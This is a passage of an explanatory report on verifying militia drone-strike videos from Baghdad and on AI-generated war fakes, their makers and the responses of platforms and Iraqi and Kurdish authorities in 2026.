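The date of the attack is uncertain. Newdick, writing on 25 March, relayed reports that it happened on 24 March. But Misbar (2026) and SOFX's *FPV Drones Strike U.S. Black Hawk and Air Defense Radar* (2026) both date the video's release to 23 March, which would put the attack no later than that day. Some later reports probably mistook the day the clips spread on X for the day of the attack. A militia drone started a fire at Victory Base on 21 March, which may have been the same attack, though none of these outlets connects the two.

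### How Misbar checked the video

Misbar published its check on 29 March. It first located the video's two scenes. It matched the radar scene to a spot inside Victory Base using a concrete wall and the radar itself, and located the helicopter scene using a pond and a group of hangars. Misbar published coordinates for both places. They are about 1.3 kilometres apart, so the video joins strikes on different parts of the base.

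Misbar's staff identified the Sentinel radar by its shape, particularly the black antenna on top, and by comparing it with other radars in the area. They compared the helicopter with aircraft already documented in Iraq and concluded that it was a UH-60M Black Hawk. Newdick thought it was an HH-60M, the medical version of the same aircraft, as did Euromaidan Press in *FPV drone strikes in Baghdad expose US vulnerability* (2026). Misbar also noticed the obscured cross, so the sources differ mostly in what they call the helicopter.

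Misbar's article mentions no AI detector. A location match alone can't rule out AI, but this footage would have been very hard to generate from a photograph of the base with the video generators of March 2026. As a drone flies through a base, walls and hangars move across the picture at different speeds, and all of them have to stay consistent with the satellite map. The radar scene adds another difficulty because it includes a second camera, whose view has to agree with the first.

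Misbar's staff did not establish the date of the attack or the extent of the damage, and they reported nothing about casualties. They took the name of the responsible group from the channel that released the video.

### What American officials acknowledged

Newdick asked CENTCOM what had happened at the base. By 6 April, according to DroneXL (2026), the US military had not commented, and it was unclear whether the helicopter was destroyed or only damaged.

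The closest thing to official confirmation came in June, in the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Inherent Resolve* (2026), a quarterly report to Congress from the watchdogs of the Pentagon, the State Department and the US aid agency. It mentions videos of militia drones "penetrating U.S. air defenses" at the logistics centre by the airport and at the embassy, and says the drones were aimed at critical infrastructure there. The report treats the videos as authentic, but the endnote for this passage cites only Newdick's article, which was itself based on the videos. The inspectors seem to have had no separate evidence, or none they could publish, and they didn't mention a damaged helicopter.

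The helicopter is also missing from the main public list of American aircraft losses, which the Congressional Research Service compiles. The service counted 42 lost or damaged aircraft in May. Army Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) noted that the service works from public sources and can't see classified damage assessments. By 5 October, the service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed 81 aircraft, but no Black Hawk at Baghdad.

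The omission doesn't show that the drone missed. But slight damage alone wouldn't explain it, because the list includes eight F-15s that returned to service after an Iranian strike lightly damaged them in Jordan. Reporters learned of many of the listed losses from US officials, and no official is known to have confirmed this one. The helicopter may have escaped, or the military may never have discussed the damage.

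### What genuine footage leaves unproved

A group that publishes authentic footage can still make false or exaggerated claims, as the Islamic Resistance in Iraq probably did when it said it had brought down the KC-135 tanker.

Its daily tallies are harder to judge. On 29 March the group claimed up to 21 drone attacks in one day. METIS's *UAV event in Iraq on Sun 29th March 2026* (2026), an entry in an automatically compiled incident database, lists attacks that day on Victory Base and the logistics centre. Iraqi air defences intercepted at least one drone, others crashed inside the airport perimeter, and nobody was hurt. The entry records no confirmed hit on an American target.

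The figure of 21 is still plausible as a number of launches. The Lead Inspector General reported more than 600 attacks on American diplomatic staff and sites in Iraq between 28 February and 23 March, or about 25 a day, though that total includes Iran's own attacks and those in Erbil. A militia can count every drone it launches as an operation, including one that crashes on the airport's edge, while a local official may describe the same evening's events as a failed attack. METIS warns that it doesn't verify its sources, and some of the 21 attacks may have taken place away from the airport, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give the number of invented attacks.

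Official totals have similar problems. In the same report to Congress, a Pentagon office counts over 500 attacks on American, coalition and allied personnel and facilities. That category is broader than the diplomatic one, yet its total is lower. The two offices may have covered different dates or defined an attack differently.

The name "US Victory Base" in the militia's caption is out of date for the site as a whole. The United States handed the complex to Iraq in 2011, and Euromaidan Press reports that Iraqi forces now use some of it while the State Department runs support facilities in other parts. After another drone strike there, 964media described the target as a logistics camp for the embassy and wrote that US forces were said to have left Victory Base in September 2025. But the equipment in the video was American, and the working radar suggests that some US forces had come back.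 A likely reason is that the military sent extra air defences to Baghdad in March to protect the evacuation of American staff, according to the Lead Inspector General.

### Why nobody outside could measure the damage

Satellite images could have settled some of the questions Misbar left open, but during the war the US government pressed two large American satellite companies, Vantor and Planet, to delay or withhold images of the region.

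Those limits make damage harder to verify than location. A checker can find the pond and the hangars using only a prewar picture of the base, and such pictures were already public. To measure damage, the checker needs images from shortly before and shortly after the strike. If the second image was taken weeks later, a crew may have repaired the helicopter or towed it away, and an empty parking space doesn't show which. American forces also withdrew from the logistics centre at some point after the war began, so equipment was leaving the area anyway.

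Even satellite images taken soon after the attack might not have been enough to confirm damage to the helicopter. The sharpest commercial satellites record roughly 30 centimetres per pixel, so a Black Hawk about 20 metres long would span some 65 pixels. A burnt-out wreck would be obvious at that scale, but a small explosive charge that ruined the rotor hub might change only a few pixels.

In May The Washington Post used images to identify at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at American military sites across the region, far more than officials had disclosed. The Lead Inspector General's report lists 1,221 missiles and drones fired at Kuwait and 2,819 at the United Arab Emirates up to 8 April, but gives no figure for Iraq, noting only that the number of attacks was "not publicized". Local bans on publishing attack footage removed another source of images. As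 a result, the militias' own recordings were often the most detailed evidence available, and the militias chose which ones to release.

### Dismissing real evidence as AI

The liar's dividend is the advantage people gain from being able to dismiss an inconvenient genuine video as AI. The accusation takes a few seconds to make and needs no evidence, whereas Misbar would have had to answer one about Victory Base with a page of landmarks and coordinates. Often the accuser only has to leave the audience unsure.

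No Iraqi official or public figure is known to have dismissed the Victory Base or embassy videos as AI-generated. American officials, who had the most to gain from doubt about the videos, appear to have said nothing. Silence was safer for them, because somebody could have quickly disproved a false denial by matching the hangars in the footage to those at the base.

A reader commenting on SOFX's report on the shelter video called the footage AI because it shows no people or moving vehicles, although the shadows suggest midday, and no American military vehicles. These are sensible things to look for, but the United States had flown more than 500 people out of the logistics centre and the embassy on 9 March, and those who remained had good reason to stay indoors. The video's length also counts against the claim, since Google's Veo has an eight-second limit and a three-minute flight would have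 taken 23 clips joined without a visible break. Nothing suggests that the commenter was lying or stood to gain, so this is misplaced suspicion rather than the liar's dividend in the strict sense.

The clearest wartime case is from Iran and is described in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), a July study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. After Iran's foreign minister posted the photograph of the graves in Minab, some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately labelled it AI-generated. Later checks showed that it was authentic. Iran's government had spent years dismissing evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, which made its claims easy to reject even when they were true. The bereaved families then had to prove that their children had died.

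The same study describes a closer parallel to the SOFX comment. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced within Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when users on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation. They pointed to garbled English lettering on his blanket, but such blankets are common in markets where the words are only decoration. As with the empty roads at Victory Base, people who knew what AI errors look like mistook a real detail for one.

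Alimardani and Rigot call the resulting general doubt "ambient uncertainty", a phrase they take from shirin anlen of the human rights group WITNESS. It can affect people who have never seen a fake of the event they doubt. During the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, some Iranians assumed that their government was inventing the civilian deaths, until they saw the results for themselves. Distrust of the state predated AI by decades, so the new tools were not the only cause. Iraqis who doubted the attack videos had similar reasons, since the armed groups that released them also exaggerate and the American military would not discuss the videos.

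## Who made and spread the fakes

Nobody has publicly identified the maker of any AI fake about Iraq, although the armed groups put their names to their attack videos from Baghdad. Captions on the Erbil picture credited different attackers, so they don't show which side made it. Almost all the evidence about origins comes from fakes set in Israel, Bahrain and Dubai. Journalists and researchers mainly attribute those to people who posted them for money and to accounts linked to governments, above all Iran's, that posted them as propaganda.

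### Fakes for money

X pays some of its users for posts that draw a lot of views, likes and replies. In March, Copeland reported for BBC Verify that creators were using AI fakes about the war to earn these payments (*AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech*). X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that "99%" of the accounts spreading such videos were trying to "game monetization". X did not answer the BBC's questions about the scheme, so outsiders can't check that figure.

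Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, told the BBC that creators need a paid subscription and five million unpaid views within three months to qualify for payments from X. He estimated that X then pays about $8 to $12 per million views by verified users, and called viral AI content "basically a money printer".

At those rates, though, a fake with two million views earns $24 at most. To earn much more, someone would need many clips or many accounts. In a 4 March post quoted by ThePrint, Bier described a man in Pakistan who was running 31 accounts that posted AI war videos. Bier wrote that all 31 were hacked and that the man had renamed them "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February. Taking over existing accounts would have saved him from having to build an audience from nothing.

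The renaming date of 27 February looks suspicious because the war began on 28 February, but the time zone may explain it. If Bier was using Californian time, 27 February ended at 11 a.m. on 28 February in Baghdad, so the man may have been reacting to the first strikes. X is the only source for the story, and nothing in it concerns Iraq.

The BBC's report includes one Iraqi item, the altered picture of the fire in Erbil, but it doesn't identify who made the picture or establish whether anyone earned money from it. The parachute clip from Basra had about 32,000 views when Samant wrote about it. At Graham's highest rate, those views would earn less than 40 cents. Payments from X are therefore a plausible motive for fakes of Tel Aviv or Dubai, which people watched all over the world, but a weak one for clips that mainly interested Iraqis. Someone might still post a local fake to gain followers.

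### Accounts linked to governments

The Associated Press gave the political explanation in a story that The Journal ran as *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (2026). Its main example is an AI-generated video of a crowd staring up at a burning high-rise in Bahrain. Accounts associated with the Iranian government shared it to make Iran's attacks look more successful. Iranian missiles had hit buildings in Bahrain, so the fake was plausible for much the same reason as the Erbil picture.

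Some official accounts posted AI material under their own names. After the strike on the school in Minab, the Iranian embassy in Austria published an image of a blood-spattered schoolbag, and Google's detector showed that Google's AI had made it, according to EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's account posted a video with real pictures and an AI-generated voice, in which he seemed to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he doesn't speak.

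Al-Monitor (2026) reported that NewsGuard counted more than 21.9 million views on X, within the first days of the war, for fabricated visuals that made Iran look more menacing than it was. The figure measures how far a pro-Iranian message spread, but it doesn't prove that Iran's government was behind the posts, because someone with no ties to the government could have posted the same visuals to earn money from X.

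Showing that a government account shared a fake is also much easier than showing that a government made it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, describes an example in *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026). It found two networks of about 20 accounts each whose posts on X drew over a billion views in the war's first month. Iranian embassies and a Russian diplomat shared posts from one network, which ISD named BRICS4CLICKS. ISD found no other sign of state backing and couldn't tell whether the people running the accounts wanted money or had a political aim.

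ISD has stronger evidence that the accounts worked together. In BRICS4CLICKS, 82% of reposts came from other accounts in the network, and most of the accounts had changed their names since the war began, often to something that sounded like a news outlet. The network drew 772 million views in a month. If every view had qualified for payment at Graham's highest rate, the 23 accounts would have earned about $9,300 in total, or $400 each. That would be a useful sum in much of the region, but it is too small to settle the question of motive.

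BRICS4CLICKS is also the closest thing to an Iraqi lead. ISD says all the network's accounts were based in West Asia, in countries "such as Iraq, Lebanon, Syria or Yemen". It doesn't say how many were in Iraq, and it warns that VPNs, which make users appear to be in another country, could have distorted the locations. The network posted unlabelled AI footage of captured American soldiers and of US jets being shot down. The Basra rumour had the same two subjects, but ISD doesn't mention any clip set in Iraq.

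Iraq's Iran-aligned militias would have benefited from fakes of burning American bases, but no public evidence connects them to any. Some Iraqis are familiar with organised posting. *Social Media Use, Trust, and Surveillance in the Arab Region*, by Omar, Beshara and Chibani, analyses a 2024–25 survey of 14 Arab countries. About 15% of people said they knew of "electronic armies", meaning bots or groups that post on someone's behalf, and the share was higher in Iraq. The survey predates the war, so it can't show who posted fakes in March.

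### Clips that lost their AI label

Some fakes began as entertainment. On 2 March, an account called @paralelverse_net posted an AI-generated video of explosions at a naval base. The description ended with a note that AI had created the video, which was "intended for entertainment purposes only". Two days later, another user posted the clip on X without that note and presented it as footage of Iran destroying the US Navy's fleet in Bahrain. The new caption said that fleeing American soldiers had filmed it.

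Uliana Malashenko of Lead Stories traced the clip through a watermark with the first account's name, which became easier to read in the final seconds. The watermark survived because it was part of the picture, but the disclosure was only in the text beside the video, so it did not carry over when someone downloaded the file and uploaded it again. The second user may have removed the disclosure deliberately or may have received the clip from someone who had already removed it.

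A clip's origin can also become harder to trace as it moves between platforms and languages. In another check, Lead Stories found that an AI video of a strike on an American base "in Jordan and the Gulf" had first appeared on Chinese social media. An Iraqi who received a copy would have had little chance of finding the original post or any label beside it. No one has traced an Iraqi fake back to a labelled original.

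### X's rule of 3 March

On 3 March, Bier announced that X would suspend users from revenue sharing for 90 days if they posted an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that AI had made it, and permanently if they did so again. TheWrap's *X Bans Creators From Posting AI Videos of ‘Armed Conflict’* quotes Bier as saying that X would find offenders by looking for posts with a Community Note, a correction written and rated by other users, and for metadata or other signals that AI tools leave in a file. According to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*, this was X's first rule requiring any disclosure of AI content.

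X's penalty for sharing unlabelled AI war footage affects only income. 404 Media (2026) pointed out that X would not stop anyone from sharing it. Users outside the revenue programme had no payments to lose, and creators who labelled their videos could keep earning. One BRICS4CLICKS account drew more than 11 million views with a labelled AI video of a missile attack on Tel Aviv.

Bier's wording also covers only AI-generated videos. Just one of the seven or so publicly challenged cases with an Iraqi connection, the crying soldier, clearly fits that description, so even perfect enforcement would have left nearly all of them untouched. Two others used AI but were still images, and the remaining four were real footage.

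X enforced the policy unevenly. About a week after the announcement, Joe Bodnar of ISD told AFP that the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with AI content about the war, according to Channels TV's *AI Fakes About Iran-US War Swirl On X Despite Policy Crackdown* (2026). One paid account posted an AI video of the Burj Khalifa on fire and ignored Bier's personal request to label it. The post stayed up and passed two million views. X didn't tell AFP how many accounts it had cut off from payments.

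Detection methods also had weaknesses. Alexios Mantzarlis, who directs a trust and safety programme at Cornell Tech, told AFP that people can remove metadata and that Community Notes are relatively rare. A 2025 study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of the notes proposed on X are never published.

By mid-April, X had removed many of the accounts in ISD's two networks, though ISD couldn't tell whether the company knew they were connected. The rule may have discouraged some creators, but confirming that would require a count of unlabelled AI war videos before and after 3 March, and nobody has published one.

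### Which platforms Iraqis use

Few Iraqis use X. Ipsos' *Spotlight*Iraq* (2025), a phone survey of 927 people in September 2025, put the share at 4%. The last column of the table comes from DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025), which collects the platforms' own estimates of how many users in Iraq advertisers can reach.

| Platform | All Iraq | Kurdistan | South | Advertising reach, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
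| WhatsApp | 74% | 66% | 75% | Not given |
| Facebook | 60% | 68% | 50% | 20.8 million |
| Instagram | 46% | 67% | 38% | 21.5 million |
| TikTok | 39% | 52% | 28% | 40.1 million |
| YouTube | 30% | 53% | 20% | 24.7 million |
| Snapchat | 19% | 63% | 7% | 19.3 million |
| X | 4% | 12% | 4% | 2.74 million |

The survey and the advertising figure disagree sharply about TikTok. The advertising figure equals 147.6% of Iraq's adult population, so it can't be a count of individual adults. The head of the Digital Media Center attributed the country's surplus of accounts over internet users to fake accounts and people with several accounts (Mohammed, 2026, *Iraq’s 40.1 million social media accounts outpace 39.6 million internet users*). The center's platform totals are identical to DataReportal's, so they probably come from the same data. The survey and the advertising figure agree fairly well about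 X, since the advertising figure of 2.74 million is 5.8% of the population.

The regional figures are less precise because they come from fewer respondents, but the gap between Kurdistan and the South is wide. A fake about Erbil airport posted on X was more likely to reach people living near the airport than a fake about Basra was to reach people in Basra. The same applied to corrections. CENTCOM posted its denial of the Basra shoot-down on X, where few people in southern Iraq would have seen it first-hand.

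In Kurdistan, 60% of social media users told Ipsos that they used the platforms to find news, compared with 30% in the South and 37% nationally. Omar and colleagues report that 42% of Iraqis follow political news on social media every day. All these surveys were done before the war, when people had less reason to check their phones for news of explosions.

Videos from X could still reach Iraqis who never opened the app, because anyone can copy a clip to Facebook or a family WhatsApp group, where X's penalty doesn't apply.

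### Rules on Facebook, TikTok and Telegram

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the three most widely used platforms in the Ipsos survey. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, explains in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* (2026), published on 10 March, that Meta normally labels an AI video only if the user discloses the use of AI or staff refer the post to a specialist team. Meta removes misinformation of this kind only if it could contribute directly to imminent physical harm.

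The case before the Board dated from the Israel-Iran war of June 2025. A user in the Philippines, whose Facebook page posed as a news source, posted an AI video of ruined buildings in Haifa. It drew more than 700,000 views. Six people reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. The page was eligible for Stars, through which viewers pay creators, so fakes could earn money on Facebook as well as on X. Meta disabled three linked accounts after the Board started asking about them.

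The Board wanted separate rules for AI content and a clear explanation of the penalties for failing to disclose it. *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* (Mansour, 2026) reports that when Meta replied on 8 May, it rejected the first proposal and was still assessing whether the second was feasible. Facebook users in Iraq therefore went through the deadliest weeks of the war under the labelling system the Board had criticised.

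WhatsApp encrypts private messages so that Meta can't read them, which makes it very hard for the company to spot fakes that people forward to one another.

TikTok had the stricter written rule. TikTok (2024) already required all users, whether or not it paid them, to label AI-generated media that shows realistic scenes. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of platform policies, recorded a labelling requirement in the September 2026 version of TikTok's policy. TikTok and Meta didn't answer when the BBC asked whether they would follow X in cutting off payments.

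It is unclear how well TikTok enforced its rule in Iraq. TechPlugged's *TikTok Removed 11.7 Million Videos Across the Middle East in Q4 2025* reports that the company removed 4,691,021 videos in Iraq in the last three months of 2025, about 40% of its total for five countries in the region. But that figure predates the war and covers every kind of violation. TikTok also removes some videos by mistake. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* describes how TikTok took down a video in which a fact-checker gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East, and rejected an appeal.

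No comparable Telegram rule on unlabelled AI footage has come to light. Reuters' *Iraq blocks Telegram app* noted that Iraqis used the app for news as well as messages when the telecoms ministry blocked it in August 2023. A Sarawak Tribune report from the same time said state bodies and pro-Iranian militias used it too. Saraya Awliya al-Dam was still posting there in March 2026. Across the Arab countries that Omar and colleagues studied, the share of people using Telegram rose from 8% in 2016 to 44% in 2024–25. Neither Ipsos nor DataReportal lists it for Iraq, so the size of its Iraqi audience during the war is unknown.

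## How the authorities in Baghdad and Erbil responded

Iraqi authorities acted mainly against genuine footage of attacks and against broadcasters and commentators they could identify. Searches in Arabic and English found no case of an Iraqi body punishing anyone for an AI-made strike video, probably because nobody knows who made those videos, whereas a regulator can suspend a television channel's licence.

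### The CMC's powers

The American-led occupation set up the CMC through Order 65 on 20 March 2004, according to the Coalition Provisional Authority's *CPA Official Documents*. Under the order, the CMC licenses broadcasters and telecoms companies and writes the rules they have to follow. According to the preamble, quoted in *The Role of Order 65 in Establishing the Communication and Media* (2022), those rules "must empower rather than restrain independent and impartial commentary".

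Iraq's 2005 constitution makes the CMC independent and calls for a law to regulate its work. But the CMC still operates under the occupation authority's order, which let the authority's head choose the CMC's members. Prime ministers have taken over that power, according to *Profile* by the Washington Institute, an American think tank.

The Communications and Media Commission (CMC) extended its reach online with its *Framework Regulations for Digital Platforms and Services* (2025), in force since 17 February 2025. Social media companies now need a licence to serve Iraqi users, even if they are based abroad, and must remove illegal or harmful content "to the extent technically feasible". The CMC can warn or fine companies that don't comply, suspend their licences or restrict their operations. Companies had 12 months to get their licences, so the deadline passed 11 days before the war began.

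Those penalties apply to platforms, not to the people who post on them. The annex of prohibited content includes defamation, blasphemy and the promotion of witchcraft, but it has no entry for false pictures of an attack. The closest entry is "cyber fraud and forgery", which the annex doesn't define.

The CMC promised separate rules for AI "in due time". It opened a draft to public comment on 23 September 2026, according to Lee's *Public Consultation Opens on Iraq's Draft AI Regulation* (2026). Lee's summary of its aims mentions data protection, security and transparency, but not false footage. The CMC had also published a draft regulation on digital content earlier that month, the Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria reported in *هيئة الإعلام تطرح مسودة تنظيم المحتوى الرقمي للاستشارة العامة* (2026). Both drafts came about six months after the fakes that Shafaq News described.

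### The sanctions of 29 March

Shafaq News reported on 23 March that the CMC had stepped up its monitoring of accounts and platforms accused of spreading disinformation. The CMC said it was tracking fabricated news and working with other authorities to take legal action. The article does not give the number of accounts or an example of a case.

Six days later the CMC did name people. It banned the journalist Hussam al-Taie from the media for 90 days and the political analyst Nizar Haider for 30, and it warned a third man, Ahmed Abdul Sada, according to documents described in Shafaq News' *Iraq bans media figures, orders Al-Arabiya report removal* (2026). The stated reason was that they had violated professional standards. The CMC also warned two foreign channels, the Saudi-owned Al Arabiya Al Hadath and Qatar's Al Jazeera English. (Some accounts date the decisions to 30 March, but Shafaq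 News published them on the evening of the 29th.)

Al Arabiya Al Hadath had shown pickup trucks flying Iranian and PMF flags and described them as PMF forces moving from Basra toward Iran. Iraqi authorities said the convoy was carrying humanitarian aid, according to 964media's *Iraq warns Al Arabiya, Al Jazeera English over coverage of strikes*. The dispute was about what the trucks were doing, and nobody in these accounts claims that they were fake. The channel took the report down, and the CMC ordered it to apologise.

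The CMC's warning to Al Jazeera English is harder to judge because none of the accounts identifies the statement that was supposedly wrong. According to Shafaq News' *Iraq warns Al-Jazeera English over misinformation* (2026), the CMC said the channel's 26 March report on the attack at Habbaniyah could mislead the public. 964media reported that the CMC also called the report "an offense to Iraqi state institutions" and said any clarification had to follow "the official position of the Iraqi state". Descriptions of the target had differed that week, so a reporter could have departed from the official position without getting a fact wrong.

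The fullest list of the CMC's penalties is in *A Guillotine Violating the Constitution*, a report by the Press Freedom Advocacy Association in Iraq, which is a critic of the CMC. It covers 30 decisions between December 2025 and May 2026, including 18 bans on appearing in the media. The CMC banned 14 people, some of them more than once. The stated reasons include blasphemy, sectarian language and a presenter's failure to stop an argument between guests.

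None of the 30 decisions concerns an AI-made strike video. The closest is from 27 April, when the CMC banned two men for 60 days over false material on a Meta platform. It had warned one of them, Abdul Sada, in March. The Press Freedom Advocacy Association in Iraq doesn't describe the posts, and its list is incomplete because it omits the March warning. Police or courts may also have acted against someone without publicising it.

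Iraqi authorities had acted against individuals over online claims before. In June 2025, Iraqi forces arrested the pro-Iran commentator Abbas al-Ardawi after he alleged that a military radar hit by a drone had helped Israel in its war on Iran, according to The New Arab's *Iraq arrests commentator over online post on Iran-Israel war* (2025). They knew whom to arrest because al-Ardawi was already well known.

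Police in Bahrain did arrest someone over fake war damage. The interior ministry said a 34-year-old man had filmed several places in the kingdom and altered the footage to show homes wrecked by Iranian attacks, GDN Online reported. By the ministry's account, he filmed in Bahrain, where police could arrest him, but someone who generated footage of a fire in Iraq from a text prompt could have been in any country.

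In September, the Interior Ministry in Baghdad threatened harsh penalties for people who used AI to make indecent videos. The threat had nothing to do with the war, according to Noon News Agency's *عقوبات لاستخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في إنتاج مقاطع خادشة* (2026).

### The poet who served tea

Ten days before the war, Prime Minister al-Sudani reacted much faster to an AI video that insulted a national hero. It showed Muhammad Mahdi al-Jawahiri, Iraq's most celebrated modern poet, serving al-Sudani tea. In a similar scene, Nuri al-Said, a monarchy-era prime minister, served the party leader Mohammed al-Halbousi. Al-Sudani condemned the video on 18 February and called on the CMC to investigate, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq probes AI-generated footage deemed "disrespectful"* (2026).

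The advertising firm Pana Marketing had produced the clips under the slogan "United Iraq". According to The New Arab's *An AI-generated ad showed Iraqi poet serving tea to politicians* (2026), the culture ministry called them "a stab at Iraq's memory". Ban al-Jumaili, who wrote and directed the clips and received death threats, said their message was the unity of all sects and religions.

Al-Jumaili also said that everyone concerned had approved the advertisement and allowed filming in their offices. The claim rests on his word, but if it is true, al-Sudani wanted an investigation into a video that his own side had approved, as the poet's granddaughter pointed out. The political analyst Nathir al-Kandouri also doubted that the firm had published the video without the politicians' knowledge.

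The case is a weak precedent for fake strike footage. Al-Jawahiri died in 1997, so hardly anyone could have mistaken the scene for a real event, and the complaint was about disrespect. The makers were also easy to find. The case does show that the government felt able to demand an inquiry into AI content without waiting for an AI law. No result of the inquiry has become public, and the press-freedom association's list contains no decision about the advertisement.

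### Baghdad's ban on strike footage

On 18 March the Interior Ministry banned photos and videos from strike sites and said its cybercrime directorate would take legal action against violators, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq bans sharing images of strike sites, warns media and public* (2026). The ministry argued that such footage could expose vital locations to hostile actors.

The same day, the ministry disciplined two of its contract police officers for filming drones near the Babylon Hotel in Baghdad and posting the video, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq imposes penalties on police officers over drone footage in Baghdad* (2026). The officers had also broken orders against filming on duty, so a civilian might have received a lighter penalty. Still, this is a known Iraqi penalty over footage of real drones.

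Two days earlier, Interior Ministry forces had stopped an Al Arabiya Al Hadath correspondent from broadcasting live in the Green Zone while air defences were intercepting a drone near the US embassy, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (2026). Armed groups also made reporting dangerous. On 12 March, PMF fighters in Kirkuk hit a Rudaw reporter with the stock of a weapon and took the crew's camera, which they later returned.

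### Erbil's rules

The authorities in Erbil acted earlier and issued more detailed rules. On 5 March the Asayish, the Region's security police, told media outlets to get permission before covering attacks and asked residents not to film, according to Shafaq News' *Erbil security bars media from covering attack sites* (2026). Two days later the KRG's Department of Media and Information issued rules for local and foreign media and for social media users. Kurdistan24's *Kurdistan Regional Government Issues New Media Guidelines for Coverage of Security Incidents* and Shafaq News' *Iraqi Kurdistan restricts publication of drone and missile strike locations* (2026) list what they prohibited:

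- live video or pictures that show the path of a drone or missile
- the exact time and place of an impact, and pictures of the damage
- casualty figures and details of how much was damaged
- pictures of military sites, troop movements, weapons, government institutions or diplomatic missions.

On 12 March the department told the public more bluntly that posting videos or images of drone or missile attacks, or of the places they hit, on social media was "strictly prohibited". *KRG Urges Public and Media Not to Share Footage* (2026) reported the statement and was published by PUKMEDIA, the news service of the Patriotic Union of Kurdistan, one of the Region's two ruling parties.

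The Kurdistan Region Security Council threatened media outlets the next day. It instructed the Counter-Terrorism Directorate to act against those that leaked sensitive information or provided "unprofessional coverage", according to Peregraf's *Kurdistan Security Council Threatens Media Outlets Over Coverage of Attacks* (2026). The directorate, which gives the official account of attacks on Erbil, was now also responsible for policing how others reported them.

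The authorities soon carried out the threat. They suspended Al Jazeera's work in the Region for two weeks and, according to a source quoted in Peregraf's *Kurdistan Region Suspends Al Jazeera Operations for Two Weeks Over War Coverage* (2026), withdrew a reporter's work permit. In the order, they also threatened to close the channel's office permanently if the violations continued, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists, which reviewed it.

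On 18 March the media department added a ban on filming or distributing images of intercepted drones and their wreckage, according to Shafaq News' *Kurdistan Region restricts war-related media coverage amid security tensions* (2026). Five days later, Shafaq's staff included fabricated interceptions and staged drone crashes in their list of fakes. By then, Erbil residents could get into trouble for posting their own photos of real crashes, which would have shown what a real crash looked like.

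When heavy attacks resumed in July, the KRG's culture ministry reminded broadcasters that they had to take all information about attacks from official, approved sources and avoid inaccurate reports that caused public anxiety, according to Daban Mohammed in *KRG Mandates Media Adhere to Security Laws and Official Sources During Attacks*. The ministry cited Regulation No. 1 of 2014 and threatened to prosecute violators.

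### The journalists' union and AI fakes

The clearest Kurdish advice on AI fakes came from journalists. On 5 April the Sulaymaniyah branch of the Kurdistan Journalists Syndicate, which had complained of hundreds of fabricated images a day, told reporters to avoid sharing anything doubtful and said it was better not to publish what they couldn't verify, Shafaq News reported. The union also called for better public media literacy.

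In July the same branch told journalists to rely solely on official sources and to stay away from bombed sites until the authorities had finished inspecting them, according to PUKMEDIA's *Kurdistan Journalists Syndicate Issues Media Guidelines Amid Regional Escalation* (2026). Reporters who follow this advice won't spread a fake, but they may be unable to disprove one, because they would normally check a video of a burning building by going to see the building.

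### The case for the restrictions

The security argument is clearest for a long-range drone launched from Iran, because the launch team may not know exactly where it came down. A live video showing a recognisable building could show them how far and in which direction they had missed, so they could correct the next shot. They could also learn something from pictures of wreckage about how the defences had stopped the drone.

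This applies less well to FPV drones like those at Victory Base, whose operators could watch the flight. It also weakens with time, since a week-old picture is little use for correcting a shot. The published accounts of the KRG's March rules include no date after which a picture becomes safe to share. The union's July guidelines are more sensible here, because reporters at least know they can go in when the inspection is over.

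Other countries in the war imposed similar limits. The Committee to Protect Journalists reported that Israel's military censor barred live broadcasts during air-raid sirens, and that people in the United Arab Emirates risked up to a year in prison for sharing pictures of damage. Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait restricted footage too.

Officials also wanted to prevent panic and keep people away from dangerous places, and some journalists agreed. The Sulaymaniyah union warned that careless reports could help attackers or hurt morale, according to PUKMEDIA's *Amid Missile and Drone attacks, Media Work Becomes Increasingly Challenging* (2026). Even the Metro Center, which defends journalists' rights, urged "utmost professional discipline" and warned that some coverage risked spreading fear, according to Shafaq News' *"Unprofessional" attacks' reporting could undermine public safety, watchdog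 warns* (2026).

Stricter control of fakes also had some support in Iraq. In October 2025 the Digital Media Center praised the CMC's efforts to regulate online content as a step against "digital chaos", Rudaw reported. But the center also cited studies in which many deepfake detectors were right no more than 69% of the time in real conditions. If the CMC used such tools to decide whom to punish, it would sometimes punish people for genuine footage.

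### The case against them

The Press Freedom Advocacy Association in Iraq argues that the CMC exceeded its authority under Order 65. It says section 8 of the order lets only the CMC's board impose penalties, yet the CMC's executive head, Baligh Abu Kallal, imposed many of them alone. It also says the order doesn't list media appearance bans among the permitted penalties. The association wants parliament to pass a law that protects the CMC from political influence. Iraq ranked 162nd in the 2026 World Press Freedom Index, according to Shafaq News' *Press freedom group criticizes Iraq's CMC over 28 media sanctions* (2026).

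Critics also question whether the CMC can be neutral about the militias. According to the Washington Institute, five of its six board members came from factions of the Coordination Framework, the alliance of mostly Shia parties that nominated al-Sudani. The acting head of the board, Mahmoud al-Rubaie, had been a spokesman for the political office of Asaib Ahl al-Haq, which the United States lists as a terrorist group. The institute has long criticized these militias. Its profile describes the board as of around early 2025, and the CMC has changed its executive head since then, so the board may have changed too.

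Both warnings to foreign channels on 29 March concerned the PMF, to which Asaib Ahl al-Haq belongs. One was about trucks flying its flags, and the other was about a strike on a base it used. That is a good reason for someone else to review the decisions, but it doesn't show that the CMC was wrong about the convoy.
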